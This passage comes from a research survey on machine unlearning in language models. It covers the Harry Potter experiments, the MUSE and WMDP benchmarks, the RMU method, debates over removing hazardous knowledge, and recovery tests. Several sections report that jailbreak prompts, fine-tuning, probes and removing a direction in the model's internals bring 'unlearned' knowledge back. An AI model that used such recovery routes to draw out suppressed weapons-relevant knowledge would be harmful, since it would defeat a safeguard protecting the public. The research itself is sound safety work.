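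Other tests recovered more of the knowledge. Jailbreak prompts raised familiarity modestly, as did prompts containing a summary of the series or the first few lines of the first book. Fine-tuning the model on 8,000 sentences (roughly a tenth of the series) from the first three books brought familiarity close to the original Llama 2's level.

The most damaging result came from changing the type of question. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score favored the method, because a high score requires Harry Potter vocabulary, which the method trains a model to avoid. So they had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions. When the unlearned model only had to choose between two answers, most of its disadvantage relative to the original model disappeared. On short-answer questions it did slightly better than the original, presumably by chance or because of its answering style, since unlearning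 can't have taught it anything new about Harry Potter.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal representations. On easy questions, probes of the unlearned model were as accurate as probes of the original. The unlearned model apparently still had much of the knowledge and had mainly stopped expressing it in certain kinds of text.

Lynch and colleagues had no comparable model that had never learned about Harry Potter. Such a model might have answered some of the easy questions from the wording alone, and would certainly have learned something from 8,000 sentences of the novels. Their results therefore show that the 2023 familiarity score overstated the forgetting, but not exactly how much knowledge survived. Experiments on hazardous knowledge usually lack such a comparison model too.

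The unlearning also affected knowledge beyond its target. Lynch and colleagues wrote about 50 prompts for each of five related subjects and found that the model had become less familiar with four of them, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The benchmarks in the original paper mostly test common sense and school science, so they could not have detected this. Unlearning a fictional world can evidently damage knowledge of related subjects, even if those are other stories rather than other sciences.

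Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, needed much less effort to find leaks. In ten informal queries, the model named Harry Potter twice and came close twice more. It correctly explained what a "muggle" is but credited the series to Terry Pratchett, and it identified "he who shall not be named" as "Voldemar Grunther". Garbled answers like these may pose no copyright problem, but a garbled account of a dangerous procedure could still help someone carry it out if only the names were wrong.

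### The novels and the fan wiki

Whether a model fails by including Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools depends on the goal of unlearning. If the goal is to remove only the text of the novels, the model can keep what it learned from Wikipedia. The answer is a failure if the goal is to remove all knowledge of the series, as a safety researcher might want to do with knowledge of a weapon. Eldan and Russinovich accepted that their method might also erase the contents of the Wikipedia article, an unwanted side effect that they assumed further training could repair.

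The Books half of the *MUSE* benchmark (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) puts text from the novels in the forget set and pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki in the retain set. According to Shkabrii and colleagues, the forget set contains four of the seven novels. After successful unlearning, a model should be unable to recite the novels or answer detailed questions about their text, but should retain the wiki's information about spells and characters.

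To build this test, Lee and colleagues gave up the main attraction of Harry Potter, which is that models usually learn the novels in pretraining. They chose a base model, ICLM-7B, that had not seen the novels, and fine-tuned it on both the novels and the wiki, so the knowledge to remove is injected, as in TOFU. This choice let them make a proper reference model by fine-tuning the same base model on the wiki alone.

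The table gives some of their results, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct text or answer. A good method should match the reference model in every column, and zeros in the first two columns suggest that a method has unlearned too much.

| Model or method | Continuing the novels' text | Questions about the novels | Questions about the fan wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
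| Reference model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0 | 10.7 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO, also training on wiki text | 0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| NPO, with a penalty for changed predictions on wiki text | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| *Who's Harry Potter?*, subtraction only | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

NPO with the penalty came close to the reference model on the novels but scored about 40% lower on the wiki. None of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tried removed the right amount of knowledge and preserved the rest. The bottom row tests only part of the 2023 method, because Lee and colleagues implemented the subtraction but not the replacement of names. This partial version stopped the model from reciting the novels but left it able to answer questions about them. Eldan and Russinovich had already found that subtraction alone was not enough.

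Part of the trouble is that the novels and the wiki contain many of the same facts. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used software to extract 41,123 facts from the novels in the forget set, each consisting of two things and a relation between them. About a third of these facts also appeared in the wiki pages. The overlap was even greater among the 2,922 extracted facts that MUSE's questions touched on, of which only 473 remained after Jiang and colleagues removed the shared ones. By this count, most of the facts in the questions were ones the model was supposed to keep. The count is rough, because a manual check of a sample from the books found that only 61% of the extracted facts were accurate. Comparing with the reference model also corrects for some of the overlap, since that model was trained on the wiki too.

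MUSE's test is also weak because it has only 100 questions. Jiang and colleagues wrote 111,855 new ones about facts found only in the novels. NPO with the penalty cut the number of fully correct answers from 25 to 4 on MUSE's questions, but only from 4,729 to 3,447 on the larger set. Some of the remaining answers may be guessable, and they report no reference model for comparison, but the original test probably made the forgetting look more complete than it was.

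Overlap between forgotten and retained material can also cause problems for a method that has to recognize forbidden questions. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports that shared names, phrases and themes made its method suppress correct answers about retained material. The retain score fell slightly on Books, from 0.42 to 0.40, and much more on MUSE's news articles, from 0.57 to 0.38. Harry Potter is therefore not uniquely difficult to separate from retained material, and real news may be harder.

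*LUME*, a later benchmark, notes that Harry Potter content may also appear in Wikipedia and on social media, and uses short synthetic novels instead. These give a clear boundary around the material to be unlearned, but they lack the variety of sources that made Harry Potter resemble hazardous knowledge.

### A bounded world that is still hard to remove

Harry Potter has proved hard to unlearn, although it was expected to be easy because its world is self-contained and full of names that occur nowhere else. The model released in 2023 still retained much of the material, and the methods in MUSE damaged closely related knowledge. A subject can be separate from the rest of science and still be hard to remove, because models learn it from many texts and in many forms. Harry Potter lacks some of the difficulties of real biology, as critics of stand-ins point out, but a method that fails on it gives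 little reason for confidence on anything harder. Success would be weaker evidence, since the method might rely on the names.

These results are from 2023 and 2024, and methods have improved. On MUSE Books, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) found that variants of gradient ascent still destroyed all knowledge of the wiki and variants of NPO forgot only partly, but its own method preserved more while forgetting more. *Replay What Matters* (2026) calls the benchmark's forgetting tasks relatively easy, and its reinforcement learning methods quickly reached strong forgetting scores. That fits the earlier table, where several methods forgot the novels completely and keeping the wiki was harder.

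Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, also argue that even a perfectly retrained model is an unreliable standard, because a model can reproduce material it never trained on. For example, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures can still draw SpongeBob. Similarly, a model that never trained on the Harry Potter novels could work out a lot about them from Wikipedia. Alkhatib and colleagues propose certifying how often a model produces unwanted output instead. This seems sensible for copyright but covers only part of the risk from hazardous knowledge, and they leave attacks on the weights to separate research.

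The biggest change since 2023 is that researchers have begun to design models from the start to support unlearning. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model in which every text uses a shared set of neurons plus a small set assigned to its source. Details found in only one source tend to end up in that source's own neurons, because fewer other texts overwrite them there. The developer can then switch those neurons off to make the model forget the source.

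Researchers trained a model with one billion weights on general web text and all seven Harry Potter novels, and a reference model on the web text alone. With its Harry Potter neurons turned off, the first model matched the reference model on passages from the books and on 200 questions about them. Given the novels' opening words about the Dursleys of Privet Drive, it continued with text about a city council meeting.

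Ghosal and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on part of the novels and tested them on another part. They also included a reference model for comparison, which Lynch and colleagues had lacked. A standard model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered within ten updates. The new model learned them no faster than the reference model did, as expected if the knowledge was gone.

Harry Potter can therefore be removed thoroughly, at least from a small model whose developers planned for it. The developers had to label the novels as a separate source before training, and Ghosal and colleagues say removal requests that match no predefined source remain an open problem. The method also removes only what the model learned from the labelled source, so anything it learned about Hogwarts from web text remains. That is acceptable for copyright purposes but would not be if the subject were a pathogen.

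## The case that hazardous knowledge is different

Most critics who doubt that unlearning can keep weapons knowledge out of a model do not object to unlearning in general. Barez and colleagues call privacy its most viable use because a privacy request concerns specific, identifiable data, whereas safety requires control over what the model can do. On this view, deleting an invented novelist is a fair test of deleting a private individual but a poor test of deleting knowledge of a weapon.

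The critics argue that harmful and useful knowledge share foundations, that a model can work out a removed fact from facts it still has, and that a capability is more than a list of facts. How much each argument matters depends on the target, which could be a handful of production details or a whole field such as virology.

### Shared foundations

A programmer who writes secure software has to know how attackers break into it, and a doctor who treats poisoning has to know what poisons do to the body. A developer who removes this knowledge from a model withholds it from programmers, doctors and patients as well as from attackers and poisoners.

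In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) describe the difficulty of deciding which knowledge to remove. They observe that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. Removing the whole course would be far too broad, but no smaller set of lessons is obviously the dangerous part.

Copyright has the same problem in a milder form. To make an image generator forget Spiderman, a developer could delete only the official pictures and miss the photos of people in Halloween costumes, or delete everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue. The novels and the fan wiki in MUSE overlap similarly. Removing too much does more harm when the target is hazardous knowledge, because people need a model's knowledge of pharmacology more than its knowledge of comic books.

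Removing dual-use knowledge may also weaken a model's own safeguards. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to notice one in new code. A filter that blocks dangerous questions also has to recognize them. A developer could move that knowledge from the model that answers users to a separate filter, but the system as a whole would still contain it.

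Li and colleagues accept that unlearning can hurt defenders and propose structured access as a remedy. Ordinary users would get the unlearned model, while approved users such as virologists and security professionals would get the original. The developer would have to verify who those people are and what they intend. Structured access would help a virologist at a large institute more than it would help a student, or the one person who looks after a small hospital's computers and never applies for approval.

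On its own, the argument from shared foundations applies too widely. Following instructions accurately is also useful to criminals, and nobody proposes to remove that ability. The practical question is how much more a given piece of knowledge contributes to harm than to anything else. Bogen and colleagues grant that some training data is intrinsically harmful or has a high potential for harm, and that developers may be able to remove it. Li and colleagues think a model could lose the history of bioweapons programmes without much damage to its knowledge of general biology or to work on countermeasures, but they say that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

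The argument is therefore strong against removing a field and weak against removing details that have few peaceful uses.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a model knows A and B, which together imply C. Making it forget C achieves little if it can infer C again from A and B. The developer could remove A or B as well, but both may be worth keeping. Weakening the model's ability to draw inferences would make it far less useful. The remaining option is to teach it an exception, so that it reasons normally except in this one step. Training tends to produce simpler solutions, so the exception would probably either be easy to get around or interfere with other reasoning.

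*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the requirement exact. Let $\mathcal K$ be the facts a model knew before unlearning, $U$ the facts that the method removed, and $\mathcal R$ a set of rules of inference. The method has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

$$\mathcal K\setminus U\;\not\vdash_{\mathcal R}\;k$$

which means that the rules do not yield $k$ from the facts that remain. If the method removes $k$ but the rules restore it, the unlearning is superficial.

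The paper illustrates this with family relations and an invented couple, Camila Flores and Xavier Ross. Give them a daughter, Ana, and suppose the target is the fact that Ana's mother is Camila. The model also knows three other facts:

- Ana's father is Xavier.
- Xavier's wife is Camila.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.

In this family, a father's wife is the child's mother. If a developer deletes only the target fact, that Camila is Ana's mother, the model can still infer it from the facts that Xavier is Ana's father and Camila is his wife. Deleting "Xavier's wife is Camila" as well isn't enough, because "Camila's husband is Xavier" is equivalent. The developer also has to delete either both statements of the marriage or the statement that Xavier is Ana's father. The second option takes one fewer deletion, but somebody may have wanted the model to know who Ana's father is. In general, the deletions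 must break every route by which the model could infer the target, so removing a fact with many independent routes takes many deletions.

A birthday drawn at random has no such routes, because nothing about an invented person's job, parents or home town implies the date. An unlearning method only has to remove the date itself, so the experiment cannot show whether the method would have handled the case of Ana's mother. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticizes both TOFU and MUSE for testing whether a model can still produce the target and whether it keeps its other knowledge, but not whether related knowledge is enough to reconstruct the target. The paper adds that to remove a fact, the developer has to work backwards from it to the premises that support it. Updating a fact is different because the developer starts with a known change and follows its consequences.

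Language models are less reliable than a set of logical rules, which weakens the argument somewhat. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) treats the facts in a model as uncertain and inferable from one another, and represents them as a network with confidence levels. Suppose a model recalls each of two premises correctly 90% of the time and combines them correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it recovers the removed fact they imply about 65% of the time. A chain of ten steps, each 90% reliable, succeeds only about 35% of the time. Removed facts that take many steps to infer may therefore be fairly safe from recovery, at least until models reason better or a user lets one try repeatedly and check its work.

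A user can also supply a missing premise. If unlearning has removed the identity of Ana's father from a model, a user who knows it can state it in the prompt, and the model can infer the rest. Bogen and colleagues call this problem "ununlearning", a term from earlier work. In their privacy example, a developer retrains a model without one person's data, but the model infers that person's health status from data on similar people and a few details in the prompt. So real private facts are less isolated than TOFU's invented ones, even though critics consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning.

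Derivability is mainly a problem for narrow removal, which leaves in place the premises from which the removed knowledge can be derived. Removing a whole field takes out many of those premises too, but it does the most harm to medicine and defence. A developer may therefore be unable to remove hazardous knowledge durably without doing too much damage to those fields.

This problem doesn't arise for knowledge that has few peaceful uses and doesn't follow from theory. Many practical details meet the second condition because people found them by trial and error. General chemistry explains why yeast makes dough rise, but not how many minutes a particular loaf needs in a particular oven. An exact baking time is rather like a random birthday in this respect, so an invented fact may be a fair stand-in for it. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who knows a lot about baking can guess a time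 that gives an edible loaf, but can't guess a random birthday from background knowledge.

Critics can accept all this without contradiction, because their argument is compatible with unlearning rare facts about obscure people or works, and clusters of facts with few links to anything else. Mukobi guessed in 2023 that bioweapons knowledge might be such a cluster. Critics reply that most useful knowledge is too interconnected, which is an empirical claim about biology and language models.

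### Capabilities and lists of facts

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge from capabilities. They use "knowledge" to mean information that is typically localized, such as a specific fact. A capability arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, and it tends to involve more of the model's parameters. A developer who wants to remove a capability therefore has no obvious forget set.

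They also suggest that a model that has lost one way of making a dangerous substance might arrive at another, perhaps one harder to detect. They report no experiment of their own to test this conjecture.

Bogen and colleagues extend the argument to what the user already knows. Someone may have instructions from another source and need the model only to explain a step they don't understand, or the model may supply a single missing detail that is innocuous by itself. The model does not contain the whole dangerous procedure in either case. Whether its answer is dangerous depends on the user's knowledge, which no change to the model's weights can control.

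However, a capability can be more than a list of facts and still depend on some of them. If every workable route requires a fact that neither the model nor the user can otherwise obtain, removing that fact blocks the capability, however well the model reasons. Li and colleagues use this reasoning to interpret WMDP scores. They take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but they don't treat a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

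So the argument counts more against tests of factual knowledge than against the idea of removing facts. Some developers already interpret such tests cautiously. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. The report presents the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and says the test does not show whether the model's help would improve a user's experiments.

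For production details, the strength of the argument depends on how scarce they are. If only a few people know a detail, removing it from the model could matter a great deal. If determined users can find it elsewhere, the model's main contribution is probably its skill in explaining and troubleshooting, which applies across the whole field. TOFU doesn't test anything comparable, because its facts, such as the fictional author Carmen Montenegro's favourite genre, take no skill to use.

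### WMDP as a closer stand-in

WMDP was an attempt to test unlearning on material closer to actual hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. As *ICCU* (2026) points out, much of this knowledge is already in models' pretraining data, so experimenters don't have to inject it first.

The question writers began with threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed and where a language model could help. For cybersecurity, they divided an attack into four stages, from gathering information about the target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. More than 60% of the cybersecurity questions concern looking for a weakness and preparing to exploit it, which is often the hardest stage.

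Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard, marked by colour. Green is general knowledge to preserve, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell. Red is directly dangerous knowledge, which they don't publish. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). WMDP's questions cover yellow knowledge. They hope that removing yellow knowledge will remove the red too, while leaving as much of the green as possible.

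Yellow knowledge can relate to red knowledge in several ways. It may be a precursor, which a person must learn before the dangerous part; a neighbour, which is close in subject but less sensitive; or a component, such as one part of a cyberweapon. Choosing precursors is a direct response to the problem of derivability. If A and B imply C, and publishing questions about C would be dangerous, a researcher can test whether a method removes A. The drawback is that A usually has other uses.

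The same choice makes WMDP a stand-in, because the benchmark measures forgetting of yellow knowledge, while the danger is in red knowledge. Li and colleagues tested the connection between the two with the 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. One model scored about the same on these as on WMDP's public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is useful evidence, but the private questions came from the same project and had the same format, and a method that made a model useless at anything resembling virology would also pass the test.

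Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of the multiple-choice biology questions come from open-access papers that models have probably read, so a model may answer from memory without understanding the subject. Bogen and colleagues add that the multiple-choice format doesn't test open-ended reasoning in which a user reintroduces removed information through the prompt.

WMDP does meet one demand from the 2023 exchange, that a method should remove facts it was not given. The method receives related documents instead of the test questions. For biology, though, these documents include the papers used to write the questions, so the test of generalization is easier than it sounds.

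### How RMU trades forgetting against retention

RMU balances moving the representations of forget-set text to a fixed random target $c\,u$ against keeping those of retain-set text where they were. Its loss adds the squared distance between the forget-set representations and the target to $\beta$ times the squared distance between the retain-set representations and their original values. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, Li and colleagues set $c$ to 6.5 and $\beta$ to 1,200.

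A two-number example shows what these settings do, though real representations have thousands of numbers. Let the target $c\,u$ be (3.9, 5.2), and suppose the model represents a token in a virology paper as (1, 2). Its forget loss is $2.9^2+3.2^2$, or about 18.7. Suppose that moving it toward the target also shifts a token in an encyclopedia article by 0.1 in each number. The squared shift is 0.02, but multiplying by 1,200 gives 24, which is more than the 18.7 that would be saved by moving the virology token all the way to its target. RMU therefore has to change how the model represents virology papers while barely changing how it represents encyclopedia text.

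A question from an introductory virology course is in neither the forget set nor the retain set, so no term in the loss protects the model's ability to answer it. Because the question shares vocabulary and concepts with the papers in the forget set, changing how the model processes those papers will probably change how it processes the question. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers that could have served as a closer retain set. They used encyclopedia text instead because RMU worked better when the two sets were clearly different, and because a closer retain set risked teaching the model the unlearned material again. Both reasons suggest that the hazardous material is entangled with ordinary biology.

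### What RMU removed and what else it damaged

The table gives the 2024 results for three open models. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, before and after RMU, and guessing would score 25. The last five rows are from MMLU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
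| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

This was a large advance for its time. Of three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B, the most effective lowered the score on the biology questions only to 43.8, and it took almost seven points off MMLU. RMU also left performance in college biology and college computer science mostly intact. A model can evidently lose its ability to answer expert virology questions and still answer most college biology questions, which counts against the strongest version of the shared-foundations argument.

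Accuracy fell much further in virology itself, where Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B dropped to roughly the level of guessing on MMLU questions that Li and colleagues describe as introductory. Computer security scores lost between 40% and 64% of their margin over guessing. These losses barely show in the overall MMLU score because it is an equally weighted average of 57 subjects, so a fall of 26.5 points in one subject lowers it by less than half a point. The project's announcement said an earlier version of the method left MMLU accuracy "nearly untouched", which was true of the average but not of virology.

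Li and colleagues took RMU's forgetting to be fairly robust, though later work has changed that interpretation. Probes of the unlearned models did only slightly better than chance at finding the right answers. An automated attack made the original Yi-34B answer a hazardous question within 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. The researchers tried the attack on just one question from each field. Further training on cybersecurity text did restore the model's score, but they considered this outside their threat model because a company that keeps its model's weights private can apply unlearning last.

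*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a later analysis of the model's internals, attributes most of RMU's effect to noise. In hazardous contexts, RMU floods the residual stream (the running representation that each layer reads and adds to) with what the paper calls "junk", which makes the output incoherent. Removing one direction from the representations clears most of the junk. The model becomes largely coherent again and recovers a significant part, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. RMU therefore seems to combine a shallow effect with a smaller, deeper one.

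If RMU mostly adds noise whenever a question looks like virology, the low virology score may reflect a topic shared with the hazardous material more than shared facts. Thaker and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since adding "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong answer lowered an RMU model's accuracy on ordinary questions. The damage affects users either way, but it is weaker evidence that hazardous and ordinary virology are impossible to separate, because a more precise method might do better.

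Newer tests measure in more detail how unlearning affects knowledge close to the target. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) generates safe questions on the border between general biology and expert virology, such as what cytomegalovirus is. *RippleBench* (2025) starts from the topics of WMDP's biology questions and adds 352,961 questions on topics at increasing distances from them. Accuracy recovers smoothly with distance under ELM, another unlearning method, but drops steeply and stays low at every distance under gradient difference and a method called TAR. How far the damage spreads therefore depends partly on the method, so a single result for RMU can't show how much of it is inevitable.

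### Removing whole subjects

Li and colleagues also tried to remove entire school and university subjects from Zephyr-7B. They chose physics, law and economics because these seemed relatively separate from the rest of MMLU, and used openly licensed textbooks as forget sets. This resembles the grid of textbooks and exams that scasper proposed in 2023, but with only three targets. For each target, they also tested the model on a closely related subject that it was supposed to keep.

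| Subject to remove | Its score | Related subject to keep | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |

RMU reduced accuracy on all three subjects to near guessing, but its effect on the related subjects varied widely. Jurisprudence lost about three quarters of its margin over guessing, and econometrics lost about a fifth. Mathematics lost only 5.4 points, but this was more than half of its margin because Zephyr-7B was already poor at mathematics.

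These experiments support the critics when the target is a whole field, since removing law while keeping jurisprudence proved as hard as expected. They don't settle whether a developer could remove a few production details from virology, which is a much smaller target. They also weaken the assumption, common in this dispute, that harmless knowledge is isolated from other knowledge. Law is as harmless as Harry Potter, and nobody needs clearance to write questions about it, but a model learns its connections to neighbouring subjects in pretraining. The critics' objections apply most strongly to targets like random birthdays and much less to law.

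## Is knowledge added by fine-tuning easier to remove?

Unlike law, a random birthday has no connections to other knowledge, and experimenters add it by fine-tuning rather than the model learning it in pretraining. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove.

Three studies have directly compared injected with pretrained knowledge, and all three found the injected knowledge easier to remove. One measured whether the facts came back, another measured how much else the model lost, and the most recent measured how quickly the model forgot. In each study, the two kinds of knowledge also differed in other ways. Which difference was responsible matters because some hazardous knowledge may share the features that made the injected facts easy to remove.

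### Testing whether a fact is gone or hidden

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a developer then unlearns the date. If the date is really gone, the resulting weights should not depend on whether the right answer was 1948 or 1949. Formally,

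$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity is no help in predicting the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with their recovery test. They make the model unlearn 785 independent facts, fine-tune it on 628, and test it on the other 157. The fine-tuning tends to undo any general suppression of the facts, but because the facts are independent, it can't restore those that are gone. Unlearning uses plain sentences, while fine-tuning and testing use four-choice questions, so a method can't pass just by disrupting one format.

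They ran the test on four sets of facts:

- Years: major events of the twentieth century and when they happened, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975
- MMLU: questions from school and university subjects, grouped into ten categories that share little information
- WMDP-Deduped: 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, after aggressive filtering to remove duplicates and questions that test the same skill
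- Random Birthdays: randomly generated names with randomly generated years of birth, such as Aidan Li, born in 1965

A model already knows many of the facts in the first three sets from pretraining. Deeb and Roger had to inject the birthdays.

Any unlearning method can reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing by damaging the whole model. The main results therefore include only runs in which accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value. The methods tested, mostly on Llama 3 8B, were gradient difference, RMU, and training the model on wrong answers.

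### Pretrained facts came back, but most birthdays did not

The result of each test is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Both accuracies were measured on the 157 facts left out of the retraining. For pretrained facts, the rate was at least 88% with every method. For the birthdays, it was under 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, but still high with RMU.

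A rate of 35% is fairly close to complete removal, because guessing alone gets 25% of four-choice questions right. Deeb and Roger also gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy on the remaining ones was 31.2%. Learning some birthdays therefore helps little with the others. After two of the three methods, the unlearned model did about as well as the model that had never seen the birthdays.

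The figure for pretrained facts needs a similar adjustment. Suppose the original model answers 60% of a set correctly. A model reduced to guessing would then have a recovery rate of 42%, and a model with a recovery rate of 88% would have an accuracy of about 53%. The second model's margin over guessing would be four fifths of the original model's, so most of the knowledge would still have come back.

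The independence check was possible only for the birthdays, because no version of Llama 3 lacks the pretrained facts. Training on some WMDP questions might help a model answer others through shared vocabulary or the question writers' habits, which would inflate the measured recovery. Deeb and Roger's filtering reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

A low recovery rate could also mean that the test is bad at finding birthdays that remain in the weights. To check this, the researchers built a model in which the birthdays were certainly still present. They injected the birthdays by changing only the first half of the model's layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test can evidently find injected facts that are still in the weights, at least in this artificial case.

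The 5% limit also does not explain why the pretrained facts came back. When Deeb and Roger ran RMU on Years so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material.

RMU's failure on the birthdays suggests that removal depends on the method as well as on the origin of the facts. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, classes RMU as a method meant to suppress knowledge and gradient difference as one meant to remove it. If RMU leaves facts in the weights by design, there is little reason to expect it to remove injected ones.

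The contrast also depended on a detail of the data. In an earlier version of Random Birthdays, a few names appeared more than once with different dates, and retraining recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery under gradient difference and wrong-answer training disappeared. They do not explain why such a small change mattered.

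Deeb and Roger warn that Random Birthdays overestimates the robustness of some methods, and they recommend testing on pretrained facts. They note that they used only one injected dataset, and they leave open how easy injected facts are to remove in general.

### The cost of forgetting celebrities

In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) measured collateral damage from unlearning in LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images as well as text. In one half of the experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 100 invented people from the MLLMU-Bench benchmark, then applied unlearning to 50 of them. In the other half, they chose 45 real celebrities about whom the model already had good knowledge and applied unlearning to 20. They used ten questions about each person, five of them with a photo of the person's face.

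The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, a variant with a penalty for changed predictions, and NPO. Unlearning the invented people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%, while unlearning the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%.

Forgetting 50 people did far less damage than forgetting 20, even though forgetting more people should be more disruptive, so the difference in numbers doesn't explain this result.

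A difference in technique is more worrying. For the invented people, Kawakami and colleagues used low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. They don't mention adapters for the celebrities. If they updated all the weights for the celebrities, the unlearning could have disturbed the model much more, regardless of where the knowledge came from.

Removing injected knowledge can also greatly reduce a model's general ability, depending on which weights the method changes and how long it runs. In the same study, gradient ascent on the invented people lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it could change both the language model and the component that passes image information to it. When it could change only the language model, the score fell to 48.8, a loss of about 35%. In a separate experiment, unlearning the same number of invented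 people in five batches of ten removed almost all of the model's general ability.

The model may also have learned its invented people less well than it knew the celebrities. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, fine-tuned a smaller version of LLaVA on MLLMU-Bench and asked it to complete a sentence naming the person in a picture. The model gave low probabilities to the correct names of invented people and high probabilities to those of 20 real public figures. As Kwon and colleagues increased the number of training questions about one invented person from 20 to 200, the model reproduced more of that person's details exactly. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) also found that MLLMU-Bench failed a check of whether a model had memorized the material before unlearning.

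Before unlearning, Kawakami and colleagues' model correctly answered about 77% of multiple-choice questions about the people to be forgotten, so it had learned something about them. But recognizing the right option is easier than producing a name. Knowledge about a person should take less effort to remove if the model learned it weakly, so incomplete learning may explain part of the difference in effort.

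### Real and invented landmarks

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful direct comparison. Its benchmark, GEMMU, pairs real targets with invented ones of the same kind, matching real faces with 40 fictitious people and real landmarks with 40 fictitious ones. One question is which country Berlin Cathedral is in, and another is which city the invented Opal Tower is in. The models had already learned about the real targets, and the researchers added the invented ones by fine-tuning.

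GEMMU also fixes some weaknesses of earlier tests. Chew and colleagues used adapters for both the real and the invented targets, so a difference in adapter use can't explain their result. They also tested the models on new images and reworded questions about each target, because a model might stop recognizing the five training photos of a landmark but still recognize a sixth.

Chew and colleagues ran NPO with the same settings on invented and real targets and measured accuracy after each pass through the forget set. On both LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on the invented targets dropped sharply within the first pass, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. The difference was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, because some methods barely made the model forget anything and others made it collapse.

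NPO ranked last of the nine methods in GEMMU for real targets on both models, so the clearest curves come from a method that was poor at removing pretrained knowledge selectively. Some other methods suppressed real targets very effectively. For example, gradient difference lowered LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures of the real targets from 75% to 4%, but it also lowered accuracy on the real targets meant to be kept, from 72% to 48%.

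Forgetting speed is a weaker measure than recovery or collateral damage, because a developer can run more passes if pretrained knowledge takes longer to remove. Slowness is an obstacle only if the extra passes damage other knowledge or leave the target recoverable. Chew and colleagues address the first possibility with a mathematical argument.

### Does going back to the original weights cost nothing?

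Suppose one score measures how well a model knows the target and a second measures its other knowledge. Forgetting succeeds when the target score is no higher than a chosen threshold. The retention drop is how far the second score falls relative to the original pretrained weights $\theta_0$.

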